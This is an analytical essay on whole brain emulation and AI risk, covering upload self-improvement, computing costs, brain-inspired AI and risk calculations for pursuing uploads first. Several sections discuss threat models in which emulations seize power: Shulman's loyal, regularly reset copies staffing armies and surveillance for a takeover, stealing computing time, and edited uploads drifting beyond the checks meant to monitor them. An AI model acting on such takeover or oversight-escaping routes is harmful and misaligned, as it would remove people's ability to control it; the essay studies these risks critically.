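All these figures are for 2026 hardware. If the first upload runs decades from now, cheap chips could have the same effect as compression, which is the hardware overhang described earlier.

### Whether improvement would feed on itself

The feedback that Bostrom described would be sudden only if the upload improved itself by editing its own software. Extra speed does not by itself produce a runaway process. An upload thinking at five times human speed could design better chips sooner, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build the factory.

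An early upload would at first be badly placed to improve its own mind. It could read the strength of any of its synapses, but it would know no more about what they do than the neuroscientists who scanned it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed trial and error as a way round this. Experimenters could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or alter their software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. They would keep the copies that performed best, use them as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Shulman expected most of the alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

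On the detailed model, a trial with 1,000 copies would occupy 20 million chips, half the world's stock. It would also be slow, because some kinds of damage would only show after a year of ordinary life, which takes ten weeks at five times human speed. Experimenters who built each change on the last could run about five rounds a year. If uploads cost $30 an hour to run, the same trial would need only 15,000 chips, and this objection would be much weaker.

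Even with plenty of chips, the search might not speed up. Hanson expected the people running emulations to find several large efficiency gains early on and then run out of easy ones. Yudkowsky thought of uploads as modified humans, hard to improve without superhuman intelligence and liable to all go slowly insane in the same way. He added that if engineers could make an upload a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad, they would also know enough to make it smarter. The feedback would then depend on an advance in understanding that an upload doesn't get simply by being software. Ordinary AI research by uploads might be a shorter route to superintelligence, and Shulman pressed Hanson on why a million fast copies of a genius would not succeed at it.

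### A large group of loyal copies

Conspiracies and governments are hard to hold together because their members want different things. In a 2010 paper, Shulman described how copies of one person might avoid this problem. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

He thought some people would already accept being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before. If what matters in survival is that someone psychologically continuous with you carries on, this may be no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. In a survey he cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who sees deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier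 might.

To control the uploads, the organisers save a copy of someone whose loyalties they want. They test further copies in staged situations, destroying them if necessary, and inspect the software directly. Once satisfied, they put as many copies to work as they can run, and after a short time replace each one with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that no copy runs long enough to change its mind. Shulman suggested that a state could staff its whole army, police force and bureaucracy in this way.

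In the 2008 debate he described how this could lead to a takeover. In his scenario, a country that controls much of the world's computing power develops emulation in secret and scans only capable, loyal experts. Copies of them take control of military robots and watch the population, so the government no longer has to fear a revolt. Other copies do research at great speed until the country can extend its control to everyone else.

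Hanson found this very implausible. He argued that human projects leak, so rivals would soon learn most of what the leader knew. A profit-seeking company would scan people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and they are unlikely to be fanatics. He also noted that even twins fight, and ideologues split into factions. In a later reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that people with the same values can still coordinate badly, and that teams and firms share values much more than nations do. He added that copies reset after a short time can't adapt to their different tasks, and if they are allowed to adapt, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind.

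This last objection seriously weakens the 2008 scenario. A guard whose memories are reset every morning can still check passes, but a researcher reset this way has to relearn the project from notes every day, and one whose memories are left alone may slowly become disloyal. Shulman's answer was to test how learning affects the copies' values before relying on them. A regime could also let its researchers learn and use freshly reset copies to guard them, but the guards would then know less than the researchers they were policing.

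Hanson expected ordinary property rights to survive in a world full of uploads, even though any upload that couldn't pay for its hardware would be switched off. Shulman replied that if whole lineages of copies were obedient enough to accept their own deletion, they were obedient enough to seize the world for whoever controlled them. Hanson answered that people could agree to the terms of a copied life before it began, which takes much less than total devotion. He seems right that the two kinds of obedience differ, since a person might accept a bad bargain for themselves but refuse to help conquer others. But his peaceful world needs a reliable way to control uploads, and a would-be dictator could use it too.

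The number of chips required is a more serious problem for the loyal group. Shulman wrote that a superorganism might assign a separate copy to watch each of the other residents. At 20,000 chips per copy, watching eight billion people would take 160 trillion chips, four million times the world's stock in 2026. Even at 15 chips per copy, it would take 3,000 times that stock.

The same goes for his example of a nuclear war in which one side strikes first and loses 90% of its population in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would see this as a catastrophe, but Shulman argued that a superorganism would treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its members as it built new hardware. It could replace them quickly only if it could rebuild the hardware quickly, and the factories that make advanced chips would be obvious targets.

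Hanson also accused Shulman of reasoning like a paranoid general, arguing that wars are rare and getting rarer. Shulman said he had not claimed peace was impossible. He expected a leading state to begin by disarming its rivals and to kill only those it thought it had to. He said rulers often spare outsiders partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and he worried that this motive would disappear if human labour became worth less than the cost of feeding the labourer. He thought that if the winner of a race could take everything, the others would have to choose between trusting the leader and signing a treaty with inspections.

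Loyal copies could help verify the treaty. In the 2010 paper, each side contributes copies it trusts to a joint team that inspects both countries. The team can send out only short public messages, and its members regularly return to saved states, so neither side needs to fear that the inspectors will use what they see to plan an attack. Shulman concluded that superorganisms make a single world authority easier to create, which raises the risk of a permanent tyranny and lowers the risk from unrestrained competition.

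### Whether computers can be secured

The argument so far has assumed that the number of copies depends on how many chips somebody can buy, but an upload or a hostile group might also steal computing time on other people's chips. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but its arrival is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if that time is easy to steal.

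Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded that whether researchers should publish their work depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, anyone who wants to run more uploads has to pay for the hardware, and the owners can refuse. Publishing the emulation software then lets many groups start at about the same time, which makes it harder for any of them to get far ahead, and lets outsiders check the code for faults. If attackers usually win, a hostile group can already get the machines, and publishing would give it the software, which may be the only thing it lacks. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to think that computers running emulations can be secured, so they tentatively recommended open research and open-source software. They wrote in 2014, and their advice depends on how secure computers are when the first uploads run.

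They also suggested, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations could then start at once. If a thousand people's scans are already stored when someone works out the last update rules, no single upload gets a long head start.

How useful stolen computers would be depends on the type of upload. The detailed version needs all its chips to exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond, and light travels only 30 kilometres in that time. If the chips were scattered around the world, with messages taking a tenth of a second, the upload would think about a thousand times more slowly than a person. A thief would therefore have to take over a large data centre and keep it without anybody noticing, whereas the compressed version would fit into a single rack.

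Carboncopies, which is optimistic about emulation, says that a malicious upload's power consumption and hardware purchases would expose it. This is a good point about the detailed version, whose 20,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 homes. But a version that ran on fifteen chips would draw only about as much power as an electric shower. Power bills would not expose Shulman's national project as a crime, because the government running it would own the data centres and command the police.

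### Whether the winner would have decent aims

An upload would start out with a human being's values, which is a real advantage over an AI whose aims come from a training process that nobody fully understands. Carboncopies adds that humans generally prefer going to the beach to destroying one another. But tyrants have had human minds too, and a takeover would require only one upload to succeed.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, therefore treat choosing the first person to upload as something like choosing a god. They want a volunteer who dislikes conflict, has long been satisfied with life, cares about justice and other people's welfare, has little interest in power, and is a competent researcher. They suggest that the volunteer be aged 21 to 65 and go through a long training period, partly so that people with doubts drop out before the procedure.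 They would not let the public elect the candidate. They would also bar everyone who works on the project, and their families, because these people might feel pressure to volunteer and the team could not judge them objectively.

They give the choice so much weight because they think it "inevitable" that emulation will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the emulation will have a perfect memory and will do in a fraction of a second what takes people hours. Neither follows from their premise that the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original brain. A faithful copy would forget things as the original does. Doing even one hour's work in a second requires 3,600 times human speed, and the detailed model reaches about five times. An upload might get a better memory or more speed later, but somebody would have to work out how to provide them.

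They also think an emulation that never dies will very probably turn malicious eventually. If so, careful selection can't solve the problem, because it only determines what the upload is like at first.

A decent person might change in several ways. Shulman thought that even a group with noble intentions could drift towards keeping the future's resources for itself once it held all the power. He compared such a group to a secure elite in North Korea deciding whether to share with everyone else. Isolation could also do harm, though how much would depend on the upload's speed. At five times human speed, other people would seem to talk very slowly. At a million times, a Shulman figure from 2008, each word would seem to take four or five days to arrive, and the upload would have only other uploads for company.

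Editing is more worrying because it could change both what the upload cares about and its ability to notice the change. Small chemical changes already alter people's moods and personalities, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger intervention. An upload that had edited away some of its sympathy might be entirely satisfied with the result. Its makers could guard against this by keeping an unedited copy to judge the edited one, or by uploading several different people who could check one another. Both precautions become weaker as the edited upload becomes more capable than those checking it.

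An early upload could also do terrible damage while meaning well. A kind person with the power to rearrange the world could still make a mistake, and might have a very long time to make one. A much smarter mind should be better at foreseeing accidents, but it would probably also attempt more dangerous things.

Shulman's resets would prevent most of this drift, but they would also stop the upload from learning. They preserve whatever the organisers chose, which may not be what Feygin and colleagues would want. In the debate under *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman suggested that the head of a company about to release uploads might pick close friends and relatives, whom Feygin and colleagues would exclude, and then test their friendship after the procedure.

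## The argument that emulation research would bring dangerous AI sooner

A takeover by an upload requires somebody to finish one. Emulation research might do harm even if nobody ever does. Neuroscientists who try to copy a brain learn how parts of it work, AI developers can use what they learn, and dangerous AI may then arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. The argument has five premises:

1. Progress towards emulation comes in small steps.
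2. Researchers will therefore be able to emulate parts of a brain, or parts of what it does, well before they can emulate a person.
3. Some of these partial emulations will contain principles of intelligence that AI developers can use.
4. AI developers will find out about them and use them.
5. The resulting AI will have some of the brain's abilities without human values.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise that AI developers would not have found something equally useful on their own at about the same time. If they would have, the emulation research did not bring dangerous AI sooner. Much of the disagreement is about this premise.

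### How the worry developed

People concerned about AI risk at first tended to see emulation as the safer option. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would offer a safer path to AGI. Participants at a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit were more worried. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote a report on that workshop for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI risk. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, quotes its conclusion. The group thought that pushing emulation technology "would, if anything, cause machine superintelligence to be created sooner", and its best guess was that humanity should not speed up the technology. Timing was the tiebreaker, so the other considerations were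 presumably about even. The report also acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected opinions.

Part of the reasoning was that neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain, would probably come before emulation. One reader of the report doubted this, because getting from a model of a neuron to an AI might be about as hard as getting from a transistor to an AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. The worm C. elegans gives some support to the first reader, since neuroscientists have its wiring diagram but still can't reproduce the worm, let alone design something more intelligent.

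In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of link "technology coupling". Two technologies are coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either because the second is a necessary step toward the first or because it is an obvious next application. A funder who wants emulation but fears neuromorphic AI therefore can't fund one without the other, and has to decide whether the two together are worth having.

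In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also from 2014 and published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that researchers' work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" first. Cruder technology would then probably produce a distorted, roughly human mind before anyone could copy a person faithfully. He thought neuromorphic AI was a bad route because its makers could succeed without understanding what they had built. He preferred AI built from mathematical first principles, because people might be able to prove theorems about how it would behave. In a 2017 paper, Daniel Eth, then at Yale, reported Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is less safe than either emulation or AI built from the ground up. It would be messier than AI built from the ground up, and so harder to align, meaning to give the aims its makers want it to have.

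This ranking depends on what neuromorphic AI would replace. Today's leading language models get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of data, and their developers only partly understand them. In that respect they are much closer to AI copied from the brain without full understanding than to AI built from well-understood principles. Borrowing from the brain therefore might not make AI any harder to understand than it already is, but if it brought AI sooner, people would still have less time to make it safe.

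### Harm until full success

The 2026 post that calls emulation research net harmful by default extends the worry to the whole course of a project. Its author thinks a finished upload would be very helpful, because it would have human values and might be able to protect humanity from AI. But he or she thinks solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because AI developers could then use some of the brain's abilities without the rest of the person. In the author's view, a project that makes real progress is much more likely to end up in this range than to finish.

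Suppose that a serious attempt does harm *H* by speeding up AI, whether or not it succeeds, and has a probability *p* of producing an upload that does an amount of good *B*. The attempt is worth making only if

p · B > H

If the chance of success is one in twenty, the good from a successful upload must be more than twenty times the harm from the leaked knowledge.

The range is wide, according to the post, because some parts of the problem are much harder than others. Neuroscientists will probably understand common cell types before rare ones, and changes that take milliseconds before changes that take days. A bigger budget would speed up a project, but the project would still have to pass through stages of partial understanding. The post describes ordinary neuroscience as less dangerous because it is fairly unlikely to produce useful partial emulations soon, whereas a project to emulate a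 whole person has to work on the hard parts deliberately.

A commenter suggested starting with animals, since an emulated mouse would almost certainly never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replied that this would still be dangerous because, while the project moved on to monkeys, somebody else could take the model of the mouse's cortex (the outer layer of the brain), make it many times larger and train it as an AI.

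The commenter also thought that AI companies did not need such help, because they were improving their systems quickly without it. The author answered that the plan to rescue humanity with an upload assumes that a human brain can do something important that AI can't. If so, that ability will be running on a computer some time before the first faithful upload, and AI developers could copy it. This is a good reply to people who want uploads for their superior intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want uploads because they could trust them. An upload could be no cleverer than existing AI and still be worth having for its values, in which case there might be no new ability for AI developers to copy.

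According to the post, a project that would need many people for many years could not plausibly keep its results secret from AI developers, because staff change jobs and merely knowing that a method works helps others reproduce it. Copying a brain without trying to understand it wouldn't keep the research from helping AI developers either, since a method for copying a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. Secrecy would also prevent the level start that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to get from open research.

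### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A team that can't measure some part of a brain may be able to train a substitute. Suppose it has mapped a person's complete wiring and has good models of how neurons fire, but doesn't know the update rules. It could put an adjustable network in place of the missing rules and train it until the emulation talks, remembers and works as a person would. The post's objection is that such a team is partly building an AI.

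Training selects for whatever passes the tests. Many different learning rules might make the emulation a competent accountant, but far fewer would also make it forgive a friend or lose interest in money as the original person would have. Filling gaps in the emulation by training is therefore likely to add a lot of ability but very little resemblance to the person. Training it to imitate people would help only somewhat, since language models already imitate people quite well without working as people do. The team would also have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete brain model into a more capable machine.

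Another commenter expected the first products of emulation research to be models of this sort, trained on brain recordings and able to behave like a person for some number of seconds. The commenter also thought it would be hard to extract insights about the brain from them. If so, the models would give AI developers little theory to use, though developers could still use a working model without knowing why it worked.

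Training a model doesn't always make it less like the real brain. Lappalainen's team trained its model of fly vision on a task, and the model still matched real neurons. But the wiring had already determined much of what the model could do, and the team could easily choose a suitable task. Researchers trying to model how a person changes over years would have neither advantage. No scan has yet revealed the rules that govern those changes, and the only direct way to test whether an emulation develops as the person would is to wait and see how that person develops.

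Zanichelli and colleagues would rather infer each neuron's behaviour from its scan. They cite Holler and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. The post replies that strength is only one electrical property, and that changes in genes and cell shape over hours and days will be much harder to infer. If somebody managed to build an accurate long-term model of a human neuron that worked throughout the cortex, AI developers could use it too.

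### Mapping the circuits behind human drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, accepts the argument's main point about organisations that set out to build a true human emulation, but disagrees about some of the research leading up to it. He thinks certain projects in connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, would do a lot of good.

His case relies on a division between two parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the core of people's innate drives. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own specific job, such as tracking loneliness. An AI built from the learning algorithm alone could learn as people do without caring about anything they care about, which is the danger in the fifth premise. If researchers also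 understood the drives, they might be able to build an AI with something like compassion.

A handful of laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that rate. A complete wiring map would speed this up by showing which groups are most worth studying. Finding the cells responsible for compassion would also require a theory of what to look for, and Byrnes says he has some ideas. He imagines a basic map of a human brain in about 2040, but in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult.

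Byrnes thinks AI developers would get much less from the same map, because a connectome is a snapshot of a brain that has already learned. The cortex repeats similar circuits throughout, so small studies have already measured most of what a full map would show about them, and the MICrONS data are already public. He also thinks developers can build AGI without knowing how to give it good aims. They have little reason to work that out themselves, so safety researchers can study it without giving them something they need to build AGI.

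The post's author remained sceptical because a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and publishing it would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. Human cortex might also contain useful features that mouse cortex lacks. The author also doubted that research could explain human values without addressing how intelligence works, because part of the problem is whether a mind's values survive as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes replied that people don't demand a solution to this problem before handing the world to the next generation. The author answered that the next generation will have human values because they will be human, and nobody can assume this of a newly designed mind. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that the map would solve alignment, but it doesn't show that the map would help AI developers.

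They also disagreed about how much delay is worth. Using deliberately rough numbers, the author said that an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years would not justify shortening a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years. Byrnes thinks a pause that long is extremely unlikely, so he would accept a small risk of speeding up AI for a good chance of learning something important about alignment.

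Byrnes doubts that anyone could make practical use of an emulation they didn't understand. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time if it has to simulate the chip transistor by transistor. The cost estimates for uploads support him. A developer who simply made a detailed human emulation ten times larger would need around 200,000 chips, and making it much cheaper would require some understanding of the algorithm. But an emulation project that learned to run uploads on a few chips would have gained that understanding, and AI developers could use it.

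### An estimate of one day

A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation. The memo presents the calculation as rough, but the steps are easy to follow.

Suppose AGI is *T* years away, and relevant neuroscience contributes a fraction *f* of AI progress. Over the whole period, neuroscience then saves AI developers about *f* · *T* years. If the world spends *S* on it each year, an investment *I* makes up a share *I*/(*S* · *T*) of the total. The time that the investment saves is therefore

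f · T × I/(S · T) = f · I/S

The number of years until AGI cancels out of the calculation. The memo's central figures are 3% for *f* and $100 million for *I*, which it takes to be about 7% of a year's relevant spending. With these figures, AGI would arrive 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days, sooner. With the memo's highest assumptions, it would arrive about four days sooner.

The low value of *f* comes partly from the history of AI. The memo lists twenty major innovations in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. Five more have a weak connection, and the other thirteen have none, including the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Some ideas that seem to be borrowed from the brain came from elsewhere. In 1988, Richard Sutton drew on behavioural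 psychology and mathematics to develop temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the errors in its successive predictions. Neuroscientists found a matching signal in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later. The memo cites the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, who argued in 2024 that in the standard examples, ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

Past averages could leave out the effect of a single large breakthrough, so the memo includes that case. If neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of producing an insight that saves AI developers five years, the expected saving is one year per decade, or 10%, which is the value of *f* in the four-day estimate.

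According to the post, the historical record is inconclusive because brain emulation is hard and hasn't got very far, so AI developers have had little to take from it. That is a reasonable warning about extrapolating from the past, but it leaves little positive evidence for the third premise. Nobody has yet shown that the next discoveries about the brain will be more useful to AI developers than earlier ones were.

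One weakness of the memo's estimate is that it treats money for emulation as average neuroscience spending, while the post claims that emulation research is unusually likely to uncover what AI developers need. If each dollar were a hundred times as useful to them as the average, the central estimate would rise from 0.8 days to about eleven weeks. Even on Schons's optimistic projection, $100 million would pay for only one map of a mouse brain. The post mainly concerns projects that get most of the way to a human emulation, which would cost vastly more. A small programme may do almost no harm because it makes almost no progress towards an upload, in which case both *H* and *p* in the inequality above are tiny.

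### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

One company, Flourish, is now trying to build better AI by studying brain tissue directly. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded the startup in 2025, and that it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about a fifth of it from Bezos. Flourish plans to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, structures of neurons that scientists think play a key role in processing information. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, the company's long-term bet is that neuroscientists and AI researchers working together can find the brain's core algorithm and build AI that needs a tiny fraction of today's computing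 power.

The investment is good evidence for the fourth premise. It amounts to between a quarter and a half of the memo's estimate of annual worldwide spending on relevant neuroscience. If emulation researchers published a convincing account of how the cortex learns, at least one well-funded company would want to use it. The post names a second group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and level of funding.

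The $500 million investment in Flourish is much weaker evidence that the brain contains anything AI developers need. The investors were funding a breakthrough that Flourish has yet to make but expects within five years. The company also puts a lot of emphasis on saving energy. It says a server graphics card uses about thirty times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. An AI that used less power wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent, though its owners could afford to run more copies. The investment is also no more than 0.5% of the $100–200 billion that the memo estimates the world spends on AI research and development each year, so most of the industry is still pursuing other methods.

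In the nearer term, Flourish wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. An emulation with fixed connections can't learn this way, so the company and emulation researchers would both benefit from knowing how brains update themselves. But Flourish plans to release this model before it expects its breakthrough, so it may already have a way to make AI learn continuously without finding the brain's core algorithm.

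Flourish is searching for the brain's algorithms without trying to copy a person, which complicates the case against emulation projects. If it found them first, a later emulation project would have much less left to reveal, and according to the post, it might then be worth racing to finish an upload. But if Flourish had the money and staff but lacked the right data, an emulation project could provide the data by publishing it.

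## Whether uploads first would lower or raise the total risk

Speeding up AI development might be worthwhile if a finished upload made strong AI much safer. An upload would start out with human values. If its makers chose somebody trustworthy, they could run many copies of that person to work on alignment, or gradually enhance one copy into a superintelligence that still cared about people. The main difficulty is that uploads wouldn't stop anyone from building de novo AI afterwards, so humanity would have to survive the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of AI.

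### Uploads as a safety plan

The makers of a de novo AI must work out how to give it any chosen aim at all, and then how to specify values such as fairness and happiness in terms it can use. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that an accurate upload avoids both problems because it already has the values of the person it copies. He also thought that mistakes would do less damage, because the brain tolerates small disturbances and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising antisocial people. A bad upload would also have only human ability at first, and no one among the billions of people with that ability has taken over the world.

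Brains may be less tolerant than this suggests, since slightly wrong update rules could gradually change an upload's personality. Psychological tests would catch this only if the change appeared before the upload started important work.

Eth proposed having uploads build the de novo AI. They could think faster than people with bodies, and could give an AI far more feedback about human values in the same amount of time. If a very competent team of uploads couldn't make AI safe, he argued, ordinary people would be even less likely to. Bostrom suggested that extra intelligence might help with safety in particular. Developers can build a powerful AI partly by trial and error, but they may not get a second try at controlling a superintelligence, so control depends more on foresight and reasoning.

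The Singularity Institute, whose 2011 workshop advised against speeding up emulation, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Soares had also proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on emulation or human enhancement instead. One attraction was that success in emulation is much easier to define, whereas regulators might find it hard to tell when AGI research had become safe to resume.

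MIRI presented this alongside its main policy aim, an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt matters a great deal to the plan because the 2011 participants' worry about emulation research assumed that AI developers could freely use the results, which a halt would forbid.

### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that getting uploads first would leave the AI problem unsolved. AI built from scratch needn't copy the brain's design, so he expected it to become more powerful than any emulation eventually. Mature AI would make emulation obsolete except for preserving particular people, but not vice versa. Getting uploads first therefore means two dangerous transitions, while there may be only one if AI comes first.

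Let *u* be the probability of an existential disaster when uploads arrive, and *a*′ the probability of one when AI arrives later, in a world that already has uploads. Humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − u)(1 − a′)

If *u* is 10% and *a*′ is 20%, for example, the total is 28%. Now let *a* be the risk if AI comes first and nobody has uploads to help. Getting uploads first lowers the total only if

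a′ < (a − u)/(1 − u)

The table shows how much uploads would have to reduce the AI risk to offset the risk they add. All the probabilities are invented.

| AI risk without uploads (*a*) | If the upload risk (*u*) is 5% | If the upload risk (*u*) is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI risk must fall below 5.3%, a cut of 47% | no cut is large enough |
| 50% | below 47.4%, a cut of 5% | below 37.5%, a cut of 25% |
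| 90% | below 89.5%, a cut of 0.6% | below 87.5%, a cut of 3% |

Someone who thinks AI is 90% likely to end in disaster should want uploads first even if they would help only slightly, while someone who puts the risk at 10% should want them first only if they would remove nearly half of it, even if uploads themselves are fairly safe. This largely explains who supports the plan. MIRI expects human extinction unless governments intervene, and Bostrom concluded that the upload-first path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

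Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. In *Whole brain emulation*, a 2022 article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton reported knowing of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation at all.

Bostrom thought that *a*′ would probably be lower than *a*. Fast and numerous uploads would be closer to the AI in ability than biological humans are, so they should find it easier to control. Whoever developed uploads first could also use their lead to work on safety. In his example, a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and has patient, careful uploads that think 100,000 times faster than people, so they could spend 50,000 years of their own time on the control problem before any rival catches up.

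This advantage nearly disappears with the computing requirements and speeds estimated for detailed uploads on 2026 hardware. At five times human speed, each upload could do two and a half years of thinking in six months, and the 20 uploads that 1% of the world's chips could run would do no more work than 100 ordinary researchers. To reduce the AI risk substantially, the uploads would have to be much better researchers than the people already available, or need much less computing power than estimated.

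The effect of a delay can also be mistaken for the effect of uploads. If AI arrives thirty years later in the world with uploads, safety researchers have had thirty extra years to work, and Bostrom thought there were quite strong reasons to expect the risk to decline over several decades in any case. The fair comparison is with a world that waits equally long for AI but never builds uploads. Some of the fall from *a* to *a*′ would happen in that world too, without the risk *u*.

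### If the attempt produces only part of a brain

The arithmetic so far assumes that people who try to build uploads succeed. Their partial emulations might instead let AI developers build a brain-inspired AI first. Bostrom pointed out that aiming for the best outcome, uploads, could then lead to the worst, brain-inspired AI. Leaving emulation alone and letting others build AI from scratch would at least have led to the second-best outcome.

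Eth drew the same ranking as a J-shaped curve. As an AI's design becomes more like a brain, safety first falls, because the design gets messier without gaining human values. Safety rises only when the copy is accurate enough to reproduce those values, and it ends up higher than it started.

To include this possibility, let *p* be the chance that an attempt produces real uploads before anybody builds strong AI. Let *q* be the chance that somebody uses its partial results to build a more dangerous AI first, and *n* the risk in that case. Otherwise the attempt changes nothing. If *R* is the total risk with uploads first, the attempt lowers the overall risk only if

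p · (a − R) > q · (n − a)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI risk is 50% without uploads and 30% with them, and that uploads bring a risk of 5%. Then *R* is 33.5%, so success would lower the risk by 16.5 percentage points. Suppose also that brain-inspired AI would raise the AI risk from 50% to 60%. If the attempt has a 50% chance of partial results and a 5% chance of success, it raises the overall risk from 50% to about 54%. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the view that a project which makes progress is much more likely to end up with partial results than with an upload. With these risk figures, that view would be enough to reject the plan.

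But if brain-inspired AI raised the risk only from 50% to 51%, the same attempt would lower the overall risk to 49.7%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much more dangerous brain-inspired AI would be than the AI people would build anyway, which may be just as hard to understand.

Eth accepted that promoting emulation could backfire. He wanted to promote only work that speeds up uploads much more than it speeds up brain-inspired AI, and proposed probes small enough to record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. He argued that uploads need that kind of detail, while brain-inspired AI mainly needs concepts. But recordings of living synapses would also help researchers work out how brains learn, which is one of the things AI developers would most like to know.

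A halt to AI development would make the partial branch less likely, but it might be hard to enforce against emulation laboratories. Yudkowsky proposes an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. An emulation project needs thousands of the same chips as those runs, and it also has to train large networks if it uses machine learning to fill the gaps in its brain model. Inspectors would have to distinguish an unfinished upload from a forbidden AI, when even the laboratory might not be sure which it had.

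### Too late and too expensive

Uploads can make the arrival of AI safer only if they exist by then. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made most sense if uploads and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. But according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, uploads will probably come after AGI and take months to develop even with its help.

Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and scientists would probably need several batches, grown over three to twelve months, to learn and check the update rules. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four more. Together these stages would take seven to twenty months, less any overlap. AI developers would keep improving their systems during that time unless somebody stopped them.

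The uploads would also compete with AI for hardware. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An upload would therefore be worth running only for work that requires a human mind, and the author doubts there is much of it. Developers can also look inside an AI and test it extensively, whereas a scanned volunteer would have died for the project and might wake up in a state much like being drunk or insane.

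A more modest plan is to keep one upload as a working example of human values for AI researchers to study. The author thinks this is probably unnecessary, because language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview people, which doesn't kill them as uploading would. Those sources can show what people value, but they don't help much with getting an AI to care, since an AI could describe kindness perfectly and still be indifferent to it. An upload of a kind person would be an example of a mind that does care, though researchers would still have to work out which of its features made it care.

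### The value of arriving sooner during a halt

According to the memo's analysis, the case for uploads is strongest in a world that has recognised the danger and halted AI development but may not be able to maintain the halt. In that world, getting uploads sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed in the time saved.

Suppose the halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, so that the probability of its lasting *t* months is about *e*^(−*ht*). Uploads take *T* months to build, and earlier investment makes them available Δ months sooner. The probability that this makes the difference is approximately

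Δ · h · e^(−hT)

If the halt is very stable, *h* is close to zero and the uploads arrive in time anyway. If it is very unstable, it collapses before they arrive with or without the investment. The expression is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means that the halt lasts on average exactly as long as the uploads take to build. Its value is then

Δ/(eT)

The author takes *T* to be 12 months and Δ to be 0.3 months for an investment of $100 million before AGI. This gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Since the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length, the author lowers this to 0.3%.

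Δ is small because AGI would redo most of the earlier research. If AGI is five years away, the memo's author expects the whole field's work before then to save only about a month, and $100 million to account for 30% of it. The author puts the chance of a halt in which uploads are useful at 1%, and assumes that getting them in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10% gives a reduction of three in a million, which the author considers probably not cost-effective.

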